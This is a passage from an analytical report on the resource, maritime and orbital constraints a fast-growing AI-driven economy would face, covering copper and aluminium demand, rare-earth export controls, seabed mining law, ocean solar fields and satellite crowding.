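| Doublings | New copper needed in total | For comparison | Aluminium that could replace it |
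|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million tonnes | 1.7 times US reserves | 40 million tonnes |
| 2 | 240 million tonnes | all that US ground may hold | 120 million tonnes |
| 3 | 560 million tonnes | over half of world reserves | 280 million tonnes |
| 4 | 1,200 million tonnes | more than world reserves | 600 million tonnes |
| 5 | 2,480 million tonnes | half the copper left in the world | 1,240 million tonnes |

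If rivals' output didn't grow, the United States would have to triple its own to reach half of the world total. That would take 160 million tonnes of copper, which may well exist under American soil, although most of it isn't worth mining today. A 90% share would require 27-fold growth and about 2.1 billion tonnes, more than 40% of all the copper left in the world. American mines now produce a million tonnes a year. They would have to produce 20 million a year if the first doubling of output took four years, as Binder's transition model suggests.

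The alliance of rich countries considered earlier would do only slightly better. If its 1.1 billion people have 200 kilograms of copper each, its known reserves, most of them in Australia, the United States and Poland, would cover 0.9 doublings of that stock. If the ground holds five times as much, the alliance could manage about 2.4 doublings, or 5-fold growth, but it would need 9-fold growth to reach a 90% share.

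These figures are for an economy that grows while keeping the same mix of buildings, machinery and other goods. About 42% of American copper goes into buildings and 7% into industrial machinery, and a country that expanded its factories would not need 27 times as many houses. But it would need a far larger electricity grid, and electrical and electronic goods take another 23%. Expanding machinery and electrical goods 27-fold while everything else stayed the same would still take around 600 million tonnes of copper.

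Substituting aluminium for copper would make the plan workable. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs only half as much, and most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger and heavier. If aluminium replaced all the copper in the first American doubling, the country would need about 40 million tonnes. Smelting it would take 600 terawatt-hours, compared with the roughly 4,400 the United States generates each year. If the economy and the power supply both doubled in a year, the smelters would use about a tenth of the electricity. That share would stay the same in every later doubling, because aluminium demand and the power supply would double together.

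A country that relied on its own minerals could probably grow well beyond what its copper would allow by substituting aluminium, though it would need more power and bulkier machines. The United States mines hardly any bauxite, so it would have to extract aluminium from clay, which is possible, but no country does it on a large scale. Building that industry would take years, and importing copper or bauxite would be much quicker.

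### Who mines and who refines

Mining and refining happen in different places. The mining shares below are the USGS's figures for 2025. Most of the refining shares are from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that monitors energy supplies, as cited in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT).

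| Mineral | Largest miner | US share of mining | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile, 23% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| Nickel | Indonesia, 67% | 0.3% | 3% | 31% |
| Cobalt | DR Congo, 73% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 76% |
| Rare earths | China, 69% | 13% | 69% | 84% (magnet metals) |

China's strength is in refining. The IEA found in 2025 that China was the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of 70%. Chinese-owned firms also control about 75% of nickel refining capacity in Indonesia, which refines more nickel than China. The United States imports its entire supply of 16 critical minerals, and China is among the top producers of at least eight of them, according to *US increasingly dependent on importing critical minerals* (Northey, 2026).

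The United States has only two primary copper smelters. In 2025 it exported about a third of its copper mine output as unrefined concentrate and imported 1.7 million tonnes of refined copper, mostly from Chile.

If China were the leader, it would be short of ore. Its copper reserves are 41 million tonnes, less than three years of its refineries' current output, and it has to import most of the copper, cobalt and nickel it refines. While the United States as leader would depend on a rival for refined materials, China would depend mainly on Chile, Peru, Indonesia and the Congo. None of these is a rival for dominance, though an American government might press them to stop selling to China.

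### China's rare-earth controls

Events since 2025 offer a test of whether this kind of dependence lets the slower-growing side stop the faster one. In April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Some carmakers outside China cut or stopped production. In October, China added five more elements and extended the rules to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. It also placed controls on battery materials and the equipment for making them.

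The October rules never took full effect. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the rules for a year from November. The United States lowered some tariffs and delayed for a year a rule extending its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. The April licensing requirements stayed in force, though China began to give general licences to selected exporters.

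The truce has held since then but is still temporary. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list, including MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. The two presidents met again in September, but Fulco reported in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that they made no headway on the controls. On 9 November, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

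China also suspended a separate set of curbs, on gallium, germanium and antimony bound for the United States, in November 2025. It has now extended that suspension to 27 January 2027, though its ban on sales to American military users remains, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. As of 1 December, the April licences still applied case by case, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) in the newsletter Global Rift.

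The controls were a confrontation in the sense used here, because China used economic force over something its rival needed. But nobody had run out of minerals, and neither economy was growing unusually fast. China was responding to tariffs and chip controls. This suggests a rival could use a leader's mineral supply against it long before the leader's growth strained the world's ore supply.

China's export restrictions also worked, up to a point, since the United States gave something up in exchange for the truce. The IEA estimates that the October rules, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure includes the full value of products that need only a few magnets, such as cars, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of losses. China earned little more than $11 billion in 2025 from all the products it restricts, so it risks little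 revenue by threatening to withhold them.

China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The agency expects it to fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Each time China uses its export controls, it gives buyers a reason to build capacity elsewhere. So far, the controls have been a fairly mild brake on the United States.

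A brake could matter more in an industrial explosion, because robots need strong magnets in their joints. Suppose each humanoid robot contains three kilograms of magnets, of which 3% is dysprosium. Ten million robots would then need 900 tonnes of dysprosium. In 2025 the United States imported about 100 tonnes of all the heavy rare earths together as metals and compounds. The leader might not be able to buy the dysprosium it needs, even though price would hardly be an issue. The dysprosium in each robot would cost about $22 at the 2025 price, and five times that would still be less than 0.5% of the cost of a $30,000 robot.

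The timing also favours the rival. During the slow first doubling, the leader still imports most of its refined materials and is only modestly ahead, so an embargo then might delay the whole expansion. A few doublings later, the leader would have robots to build its own refineries, and the same embargo would cause much less delay.

### Buy, stockpile, substitute or seize

Switching suppliers costs little when a mineral is used in small amounts. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%. Refineries outside the leading producers cost between 20% and over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, but the metal is such a small part of the final product that customers would scarcely notice. The IEA thinks $60 billion over ten years would be enough to diversify the supply of magnet metals.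 The US government has guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years, so that cheaper Chinese supplies can't drive it out of business.

Processing is an obstacle as well as money. Many new projects are mines rather than refineries, and the IEA expects planned magnet factories outside China to have capacity for only a third of the rare earths mined outside China in 2035. Only one company outside China makes the equipment for an important step that helps magnets resist heat, and that equipment reportedly costs over ten times as much as in China. A leader with very capable AI might work out such processes quickly, which would remove perhaps the strongest part of China's hold.

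Buying the 80 million tonnes of copper for one American doubling would cost about $780 billion at the 2025 London price, which a country with an economy of around $30 trillion could afford. But that much copper is three and a half years of world mine output, and the IEA expects supply to fall 25% short of demand in 2035 even without an industrial explosion. A leader that bought on this scale would push up the price for everyone else, and some governments would probably limit exports to protect their own industries.

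Countries that are no one's rival also restrict mineral sales. In February 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo banned cobalt exports because the price was too low, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. The quota for 2026 is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what the country mined in 2025. The price of cobalt rose by about 130%.

Stockpiles are the cheapest protection against a sudden cut-off. For the 11 minerals most at risk, the IEA puts the net cost to countries outside the dominant supplier at under $900 million a year. In February 2026 the USGS (2026) highlighted Project Vault, a new American reserve of rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals. But governments don't always follow through. In 2025 the United States invited offers for 7,480 tonnes of cobalt, close to a year's consumption, and cancelled the purchase later that year. Fast growth also makes a stockpile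 run out sooner. A reserve that covers a year of today's use would last about six weeks after consumption had doubled three times.

Substitutes take longer to arrive, but they last. Batteries made with iron and phosphorus have already replaced cobalt-based ones in much of the Chinese market, and aluminium can replace copper in most uses. Substitutes are usually larger or heavier, or need more power, which matters less in a factory on land than in a fighter aircraft or a missile. A leader could therefore keep scarce metals for weapons and use common ones everywhere else. The materials that are hardest to replace are needed only in small quantities, so they are also the easiest to store.

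Even with stocks, substitutes and plenty of ore, a country can lose mineral output if it lacks a processing chemical that it did not stockpile. In 2026, war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes. Refiners use sulphuric acid to process copper, nickel, cobalt and rare earths, and in May China restricted its exports of the acid. For some producers, acid became a bigger cost than energy.

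The cost of seizing foreign mines is hard to estimate, but it can be compared with the value of what they produce. All the copper mined worldwide in 2025 was worth roughly $220 billion, about a quarter of annual American military spending, and all the cobalt about $10 billion. A government could buy the world's entire annual output of most minerals for less than a large war would cost. If it seized the mines instead, it would still have to pay to run them and guard them against the people who live nearby. It also couldn't seize the refineries that give China its hold over mineral supplies without attacking a nuclear power.

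That calculation depends on metal being for sale. In the later doublings, a leader would want more copper than the market could supply, and robots might make occupying a mining region cheaper than ever. The temptation would be greatest for a leader that had put off building substitutes, since one that had switched to aluminium would have little reason to seize copper.

The main targets would be Chile, Peru, Indonesia and the Congo. None has nuclear weapons to deter an attack, as China and Russia do, although a nuclear power might decide to defend them. Rivals already own property there. Chinese firms invested about $120 billion in foreign mining between 2023 and 2025, so an American leader that took over a Congolese copper mine could easily be taking it from a Chinese company.

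## Oceans and the seabed

A leader that ran short of land or ore might find space and minerals at sea without buying out or conquering anyone. The oceans cover about 361 million square kilometres, nearly 40 times the area of the United States, and about three-fifths of that area lies outside any country's waters. Davidson calls this water unclaimed, but its legal status is more complicated.

### Who controls what

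The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the sea by distance from the coast. A coastal state has a territorial sea out to 12 nautical miles (22 km), where it is sovereign over the water, the seabed and the air above, though foreign ships may pass through peacefully. It also has an exclusive economic zone out to 200 nautical miles (370 km). It alone may exploit the fish, minerals and energy there, and it decides who may build what, but it does not own the water. Everyone else may sail through, fly over and lay cables. Together, territorial seas and exclusive economic zones cover about 140 million square kilometres.

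The remaining 220 million square kilometres or so are the high seas, where ships of any country may sail and fish, and where no state can validly claim sovereignty. Different rules apply to the seabed underneath. The Convention makes the international seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind", so no state or company may claim or own them, and everyone is supposed to share the proceeds. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, grants contracts to explore there, and only it could license any future mining.

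All parties to the Convention belong to the Authority. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 172 member states, plus the European Union and a few others. Of the nine nuclear powers, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have joined, but the United States, Israel and North Korea have not. Turkey, Iran and Venezuela have not joined either.

The United States accepts most of the Convention as customary law but refused to sign in 1982 because of the seabed rules. A 1994 agreement rewrote those rules to meet the objections of rich countries. For example, it dropped a limit of 46,500 tonnes of nickel a year on any single mining project, about 1% of what the world mines today. The US Senate never approved the revised treaty. Of the United States and China, which may be the most likely leader and rival, only China belongs to the seabed regime.

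### Mining the seabed

The richest known seabed metal deposits are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where potato-sized lumps of metal called nodules lie on the mud four to six kilometres down. The usual estimate is 21 billion tonnes of nodules across about 4.5 million square kilometres, containing roughly 270 million tonnes of nickel, 226 million of copper and 44 million of cobalt. That is about twice the nickel reserves on land and four times the cobalt reserves, so the nodules could relieve the shortages of these metals that a leader would face.

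Copper would run out much sooner. The first doubling of the American copper stock would need 80 million tonnes, or over a third of the copper in the Zone, and machines would have to sweep about 1.6 million square kilometres of seabed to collect it. Two doublings would use nearly all the Zone's copper. Nodules could give a leader time to build up aluminium production, but they could not supply a long expansion.

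Other countries also have a stake in the Zone. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, with the largest concentration in the Zone, as the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) notes in *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*. China holds five, more than any other country. None of these contracts permits commercial mining, because the Authority has not finished the rules for it. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (Research Institute for Sustainability, 2026) projects that negotiations will run into 2027. In July 2026 delegates made progress on test mining and on preventing monopolies. Measures against monopolies would matter a great deal to a country trying to produce most of the world's output.

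In April 2025 the White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) directed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up exploration licences and mining permits for international waters under a 1980 American law. One stated aim is to counter China's influence over seabed minerals. The law claims no sovereignty over the seabed, and Washington holds that collecting nodules is a freedom of the high seas, much like fishing. The order also asked officials to study whether an international benefit-sharing scheme would be feasible, which leaves open paying other countries.

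The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, submitted a single application through its American subsidiary to explore and mine the seabed. Its *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) announced in August that the application had reached the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Such a notice confirms that an application is complete and invites comments, but does not approve it. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September because NOAA had certified an exploration application from the company without showing the public the supporting studies, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In the latest update, on 9 November, the company said that NOAA should decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The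 Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The company has also kept its international contracts. Two of its subsidiaries explore under the Authority, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. When the Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, the two subsidiaries took it to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the chamber's first contested case. The chamber's orders of 18 July are provisional and leave the main dispute undecided. The same month, the Authority extended the Nauru-sponsored contract, as PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reported. The company would have less reason to keep its international contracts if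 it trusted an American permit to give it secure rights.

Other governments have objected. China's foreign ministry said in 2025 that the American order violated international law, and Leticia Carvalho, who heads the Authority, said any unilateral mining would too. At the July 2026 meeting the members unanimously backed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining on the international seabed, and discussed asking the tribunal for an opinion on activities outside the Convention. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, China, Russia and the African states complained that American applications overlap about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for its own future mining arm and for developing countries.

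China objects to who hands out the seabed mining sites, not to the mining itself, and it pressed the meeting to finish the rules. So far it has protested and made legal arguments without threatening force or an embargo, which suggests that a small dispute of this kind can stay peaceful. But mining enough copper for one American doubling would take about 20 times the area now in dispute, including sites that China, Russia and others have spent years exploring.

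The Convention also gives its parties a quieter way to resist. They must not recognise anyone's rights to minerals taken outside its rules, so a party could refuse to import or refine the metal. The Metals Company has tested its nodules at a smelter in Japan, which is a party, so the issue could become awkward even among allies.

Mining in a country's own waters avoids the dispute with the Authority. In November 2026 the US government awarded its first deep-sea exploration leases in federal waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, which is almost the area of England and works out at less than $50 per square kilometre. Ten days later, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that a federal court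 had halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had failed to assess the risk to endangered marine life. The US courts have therefore slowed the country's seabed mining more than any rival has.

### How much sea a solar economy would cover

Sunlight could support far more growth than seabed nodules could. At 20 watts per square metre, the figure used for land, each million square kilometres of panels yields 20 TW, slightly more than the world uses now.

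| | 100 TW | 1,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Area of panels | 5 million km² | 50 million km² |
| US economic zone (11.4 million km²) | 44% of it | 4.4 times as much |
| Zones of the rich-country alliance (about 50 million km²) | 10% of them | all of them |
| High seas (about 220 million km²) | 2% of them | 23% of them |

The assumed 20 watts per square metre may be slightly high. The largest solar plant at sea, which China built off Shandong in 2024, should average about 17. That plant stands on steel piles in shallow water, and nobody has run a big plant on the open ocean, where it would have to survive storms and salt for years. Better panels could double the yield and halve every area in the table.

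The US exclusive economic zone is larger than the country itself, and about half of it surrounds Hawaii and other Pacific islands, where the sun is strong. Solar panels on a tenth of US land and a third of the zone would together supply about 94 TW, more than the 81 TW the United States would need to reach 90% of world output if its rivals did not grow. This would allow almost five doublings without building anything on the high seas.

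If rivals grew half as fast as the leader, the leader would need about 2,190 TW to reach 90%. The panels would cover 109 million square kilometres, half the area of the high seas. At that scale, the leader could not keep to empty parts of the ocean.

China would run out of its own sea much sooner. It claims about 3 million square kilometres, enough for 60 TW of solar power, but its neighbours contest all but roughly 0.9 million, enough for 18 TW. Most of the sea China would need for solar power is therefore also claimed by other countries.

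The calmest water, and the easiest to build on, lies near the equator, around Indonesia and off West Africa. Much of it falls inside the exclusive economic zones of countries there, so a leader would have to rent it. The rent could make Indonesia very rich, and such a deal looks more promising than building in mid-ocean, but it would still give Indonesia's other neighbours reason to worry.

Factories could also operate at sea. Oil companies already run offshore plants that liquefy natural gas, including one off Australia that is 488 metres long. Data centres would suit the ocean even better, since they need only power, cooling water and a data cable.

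### What the law allows and leaves open

Inside its own zone, a country has the exclusive right to build installations and to authorise others to build them. It may normally keep ships up to 500 metres away from each one, but it must show "due regard" for other countries' rights and may not build where an installation would interfere with recognised sea lanes essential to international shipping. Foreign ships, including warships, may sail anywhere in the zone, so a solar field covering a third of it would take away a freedom that every navy now uses. The Convention provides only that states should settle such unforeseen conflicts fairly, in light of all the circumstances.

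On the high seas, the Convention gives every state the freedom to build artificial islands and other installations. The same "due regard" requirement applies, but there is no limit on size, and no office issues permits for power plants. The Seabed Authority's powers cover minerals, so they would not extend to a solar plant anchored to the bottom. The builder would gain no territory or territorial sea. The Convention sets safety zones for mining equipment on the international seabed but has no comparable rule for floating power stations, so a rival's trawlers could sail up to one.

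The drafters were presumably thinking of oil platforms and research stations. The text does not specify whether covering a million square kilometres would be a legitimate use of a freedom or, in effect, an appropriation. Lawyers could argue either side, and a leader would probably finish building before any court ruled.

The High Seas Treaty, in force since 17 January 2026, fills part of this gap. Its parties must assess the environmental effects of activities they plan on the high seas, and they can create protected areas there by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. But the state in charge of a project still decides whether it goes ahead, a party can opt out of a protected area on certain grounds, and the treaty exempts military activities. China has ratified it, the United States has signed but not ratified, and Russia has done neither. The treaty's procedures would therefore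 apply to a fast-growing China but not to a fast-growing United States.

### Shipping, fishing and submarines

Ships carry about 80% of world trade by volume, but they mostly follow predictable routes, so a builder could cover 2% of the high seas with solar panels and leave wide corridors open without lengthening many voyages. At 23% coverage, the corridors would matter far more, because whoever ran the solar fields could close them.

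Fishing would be harder to accommodate. The high seas supply only about 5% of the world's marine catch, and fleets from China, Taiwan, Japan, Indonesia, Spain and South Korea do most of the fishing there, so a leader could compensate them cheaply. But covering fifty million square kilometres, about 14% of the sea surface, with panels would block the light that plankton need, and plankton feed nearly everything else in the open ocean. Tuna and other stocks migrate between the high seas and national zones, so the damage would reach coastal fisheries thousands of kilometres away, in countries that had no say in the construction.

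The most dangerous conflict at sea would be over submarines. Floating panel arrays could carry underwater microphones, and a field covering a million square kilometres, with its own power and data cables, would make an excellent listening network. Rivals could not easily check whether the owner was using it that way. A leader that could track missile submarines would threaten their owners' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, on which their safety rests. A nuclear power would take far greater risks to protect that ability than to protect its fisheries.

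How serious this is depends on who builds and where. The United States, Britain and France send their missile submarines into the open ocean. Russia and, as far as outsiders can tell, China keep most of theirs closer to home, in waters such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where their ships and aircraft can protect them. A Chinese solar field in the central Pacific might therefore alarm Washington more than an American one would alarm Beijing. Keeping fields away from patrol areas would help, but navies keep the locations of those areas secret.

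### The South China Sea

The South China Sea is an example of a growing power building in waters that others also claim. China's maps enclose most of the sea within a dashed line that overlaps claims by Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan. China fought Vietnamese forces there twice, taking the Paracel Islands in 1974 and killing 64 Vietnamese at a reef in 1988, but since then it has mostly extended its control without shooting.

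In 2014 a Chinese state company moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam claims near the Paracel Islands. Ships from both sides rammed each other for weeks, a Vietnamese fishing boat sank, and rioters in Vietnam attacked foreign factories. China withdrew the rig after two and a half months, a month ahead of schedule. A floating power plant would be a similar installation, but it would have to stay for decades.

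Between 2013 and 2016 China dredged sand onto seven reefs in the South China Sea and built runways and harbours on several of them. In 2016 a tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources inside its dashed line, and that piling sand on a reef does not create an exclusive economic zone. China rejected the ruling and kept the islands. The United States sails warships past the islands but has never tried to remove them.

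Chinese coast guard ships now use water cannon against Philippine boats and sometimes ram them. In 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in one clash, and a month later the two governments agreed on a procedure for supplying a disputed Philippine outpost. This confrontation involves force, but it has gone on for more than ten years without becoming a war. China has kept what it built. In response, Vietnam has enlarged its own islands, and the Philippines has opened more of its bases to American troops.

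The 100 TW solar field would be nearly 400,000 times as large as all the land China created there, which amounts to about 13 square kilometres. The comparison exaggerates the danger in one way, because the reefs lie close to several rivals and China put military bases on them, neither of which is true of the central Pacific. But a contested claim can also yield very little. The 2016 tribunal placed the gas under Reed Bank within the Philippines' rights, yet the gas remains undeveloped because companies are reluctant to drill where ships get rammed. A leader that needs power within a year or two would gain nothing from waters where it can't build safely.

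### Whether unclaimed water is free for the taking

Davidson's view of the high seas as unclaimed has more legal support than it might seem. Any state may build there, nobody loses territory, and a considerate builder using a few percent of the surface could avoid most existing users. History is also somewhat encouraging, because countries have claimed parts of the ocean before with very little bloodshed. In 1945 President Truman announced that the United States would control the resources of its continental shelf. Chile and Peru claimed 200 miles of sea two years later, and by 1982 countries had agreed to put well over a third of the ocean under national jurisdiction.

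That enclosure was peaceful largely because every coastal state received a share. A leader that filled the high seas on its own would offer other states nothing in return. A country that expects its own industrial explosion in five years will also want sunny, calm ocean for itself, and it couldn't use the good sites the leader occupies. On this view, the leader's construction is a provocation even if it doesn't disrupt shipping.

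Which view is right seems to depend mostly on scale. Up to about 100 TW, a leader with a large economic zone has little need to go further out, and it could get more by renting from equatorial countries. Near 1,000 TW, it would occupy much of the high seas, which all countries share, and rivals would have good reason to treat that as a seizure. An agreement that gave each country a portion of the high seas, or a share of the revenue, might prevent this, but rivals would have to negotiate it before the leader had built so much that it no longer needed their consent.

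Until then, the leader would have a weakness at sea that it doesn't have on land. A nuclear threat over floating panels a thousand kilometres from the nearest coast would not be very believable. A rival might well cut the cables of a power station in the mid-Pacific even if it would never bomb one in Nevada. In 2022 saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which had cost many billions of dollars, under the Baltic, and no state retaliated with force.

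## Airspace, orbits and moving industry off the planet

A leading country that had filled its own land and sea could still build upwards. By law, each country owns the airspace above its territory, but no country can own any part of outer space.

### Where a country's sky ends

The 1944 Chicago Convention gives each state full sovereignty over the air above its land and territorial sea, so foreign airliners need permission to cross it. As with a foreign mine, a leading country can pay to use another's airspace, but the owner can refuse. In 2022 Russia and the European Union closed their airspace to each other's airlines, and the flight from Helsinki to Tokyo lengthened from about nine hours to thirteen. Closures like these would hardly slow an industrial explosion, since factories at home don't need foreign airspace and heavy goods travel by sea.

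Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which every major power has joined, no state may appropriate any part of space by claiming, using or occupying it. No treaty sets the height at which airspace ends, though many people put it at 100 km. In practice, states treat airspace and space very differently. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States at a height of about 18 km. Chinese reconnaissance satellites cross the country every day, a few hundred kilometres higher, without being shot down.

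### How states ration orbits

No one owns orbits, but states still ration them through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that coordinates the radio frequencies satellites use.

A satellite 35,786 km above the equator takes one day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it. These geostationary satellites all share one ring, about 265,000 km long. They have plenty of physical room, but a dish on the ground can't separate the signals of two satellites that sit close together and broadcast on the same frequency. Satellites that share a frequency therefore usually sit about two degrees apart, which leaves room for roughly 180 around the ring.

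In some frequency bands, the ITU reserves a geostationary position for every member state, whether or not the state uses it. In the other bands, the first country to file has priority. In the late 1980s Tonga filed for 16 positions, ended up with about half a dozen, and rented them out. When Indonesia put a satellite into one of Tonga's positions in 1993, the two governments negotiated a settlement.

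No country has a reserved share of low orbit, below about 2,000 km. A government files its planned orbits, frequencies, signal strength and service area, and the ITU publishes the details so that other countries can spot overlaps. The parties then negotiate changes to frequency, power or beam direction, according to *我国主导推动ITU通过月球探索决议 频谱治理开启新篇章* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site China.com. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) explains that anyone who files later has to coordinate with the earlier filer, even if the earlier filer has launched nothing. The first filer must launch 10% of its satellites within nine years, half within twelve and all of them within fourteen. A filer that misses the first deadline keeps its filing, but its constellation is capped at ten times the number of satellites it already has in orbit.

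### Who has filed for what

Far fewer satellites are in orbit than are planned. More than 15,000 working satellites were in orbit in May 2026, according to *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), a review for the Secure World Foundation. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) gave the European Space Agency's count as 16,910, including dead ones. SpaceX had 10,653 in June, according to the Serbian news item *Kina rezervisala 244.000 orbit, SpaceX drži 10.653 satelita* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the working total.

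The table lists the largest plans as of early December 2026. The figures for American computing satellites are from Shi and Christensen.

| System | Country | Satellites planned | In orbit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | US | 1,000,000 | none | US approval on 25 November 2026 |
| CTC-1 and CTC-2 | China | 193,000 | none | ITU filings |
| Starcloud | US | 88,000 | 1 test satellite | awaiting US approval |
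| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | US | 51,600 | none | awaiting US approval |
| Starlink (SpaceX) | US | 42,000 | about 10,650 | operating |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | US | 20,000 | none | awaiting US approval |
| Qianfan | China | about 15,000 | 201 in June | launching |

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied for approval of Starmind, a planned network of data centres in orbit, to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio. SpaceX described the project as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power, according to the FCC's (2026) notice of the application. The FCC approved the project less than ten months later. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Smith (2026) in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The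 approved orbits lie between 500 and 1,002 km up, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

The approval requires SpaceX to submit a final debris plan before it launches any Starmind satellite that will operate above 600 km, and the FCC wants more detail on a proposal to send retired satellites into orbit around the Sun, according to the technology news site TechSpot (2026). The agency was more cautious in January, when it allowed 7,500 more Starlink satellites but put off a decision on another 14,988, mostly meant for orbits above 600 km (SatNews, 2026).

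China is further from launching the satellites it has filed for. Chinese applicants have requested about 244,000, and the country has between 1,300 and 1,900 in orbit. China filed for the two biggest constellations in December 2025, and to keep its full claim to them it would need about 19,000 of their satellites in orbit by the end of 2034. The Serbian item adds that the company behind those two filings was created one day before it applied. TechNews' *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積* (2026) reports that critics call the filings frequency hoarding. The launches may eventually follow, but Qianfan, a Chinese rival to Starlink, is under pressure to speed up, according to Ling (2026), in *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone*.

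Together, the plans in the table would multiply the number of working satellites more than 90-fold, or between six and seven doublings. Rivals can therefore come into contact in low orbit without an industrial explosion.

### How crowding limits low orbit

Radio rules don't allocate physical space in orbit. Starmind's satellites will communicate mainly by laser, which the ITU does not coordinate, so a frequency filing does little to determine who may occupy a given altitude. Shi and Christensen warn that the ITU and the FCC may both fail to deal adequately with physical congestion. The FCC also ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment fall outside its authority.

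Satellites in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second, and when two cross paths, their relative speed is usually around ten kilometres a second. Operators avoid collisions by predicting close approaches and moving one of the satellites. SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites made about 144,000 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, up from about 50,000 in the previous six months, partly because it had lowered the level of risk at which it moves a satellite. That is roughly 40 manoeuvres a year for each satellite. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one manoeuvre every second.

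The number would probably be higher, because close approaches between uncoordinated satellites rise with the square of the number of satellites. If 60 times as many satellites moved at random through the same heights, there would be 3,600 times as many close approaches. A single operator such as SpaceX could have far fewer among its own satellites by flying them in formation, but other operators would still have to cross their orbits to reach anything higher. The most valuable orbits for solar power follow the line between day and night, where satellites are in sunlight almost all the time. At a height of 700 km such an orbit is about 44,000 km long, so a million satellites spaced a kilometre apart would fill 23 of them.

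Satellites also have to remain able to avoid collisions. Sarah Thiele and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if satellites lost the ability to manoeuvre, for example in a severe solar storm, a serious collision would be likely within days, whereas in 2018 it would have taken several months.

Each collision creates fragments that can hit other satellites. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA showed in 1978 that above some density of objects in orbit, the fragments would cause further collisions faster than the thin upper air could drag them down. How long an object stays up depends heavily on its height. A dead satellite at 500 km usually falls within several years, but at 800 km it can stay up for centuries, and above 1,000 km for a thousand years or more. China destroyed one of its own satellites at about 860 km in a 2007 weapons test, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces, many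 of which are still there.

Published estimates of how many satellites low orbit can hold differ enormously. Hugh Lewis and Kessler calculated in 2025 that most heights between about 520 and 1,000 km already contain enough large objects for debris to grow without limit, even if the number of large objects stayed constant. The growth would take decades or centuries, but Starmind is approved for almost exactly this band. Models from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have allowed for millions of satellites, assuming that working satellites dodge nearly everything and operators remove nearly all the dead ones. Another MIT group, led by William Parker, found that carbon dioxide could cut the capacity by half to two-thirds by 2100, because it thins the upper air and so debris falls more slowly.

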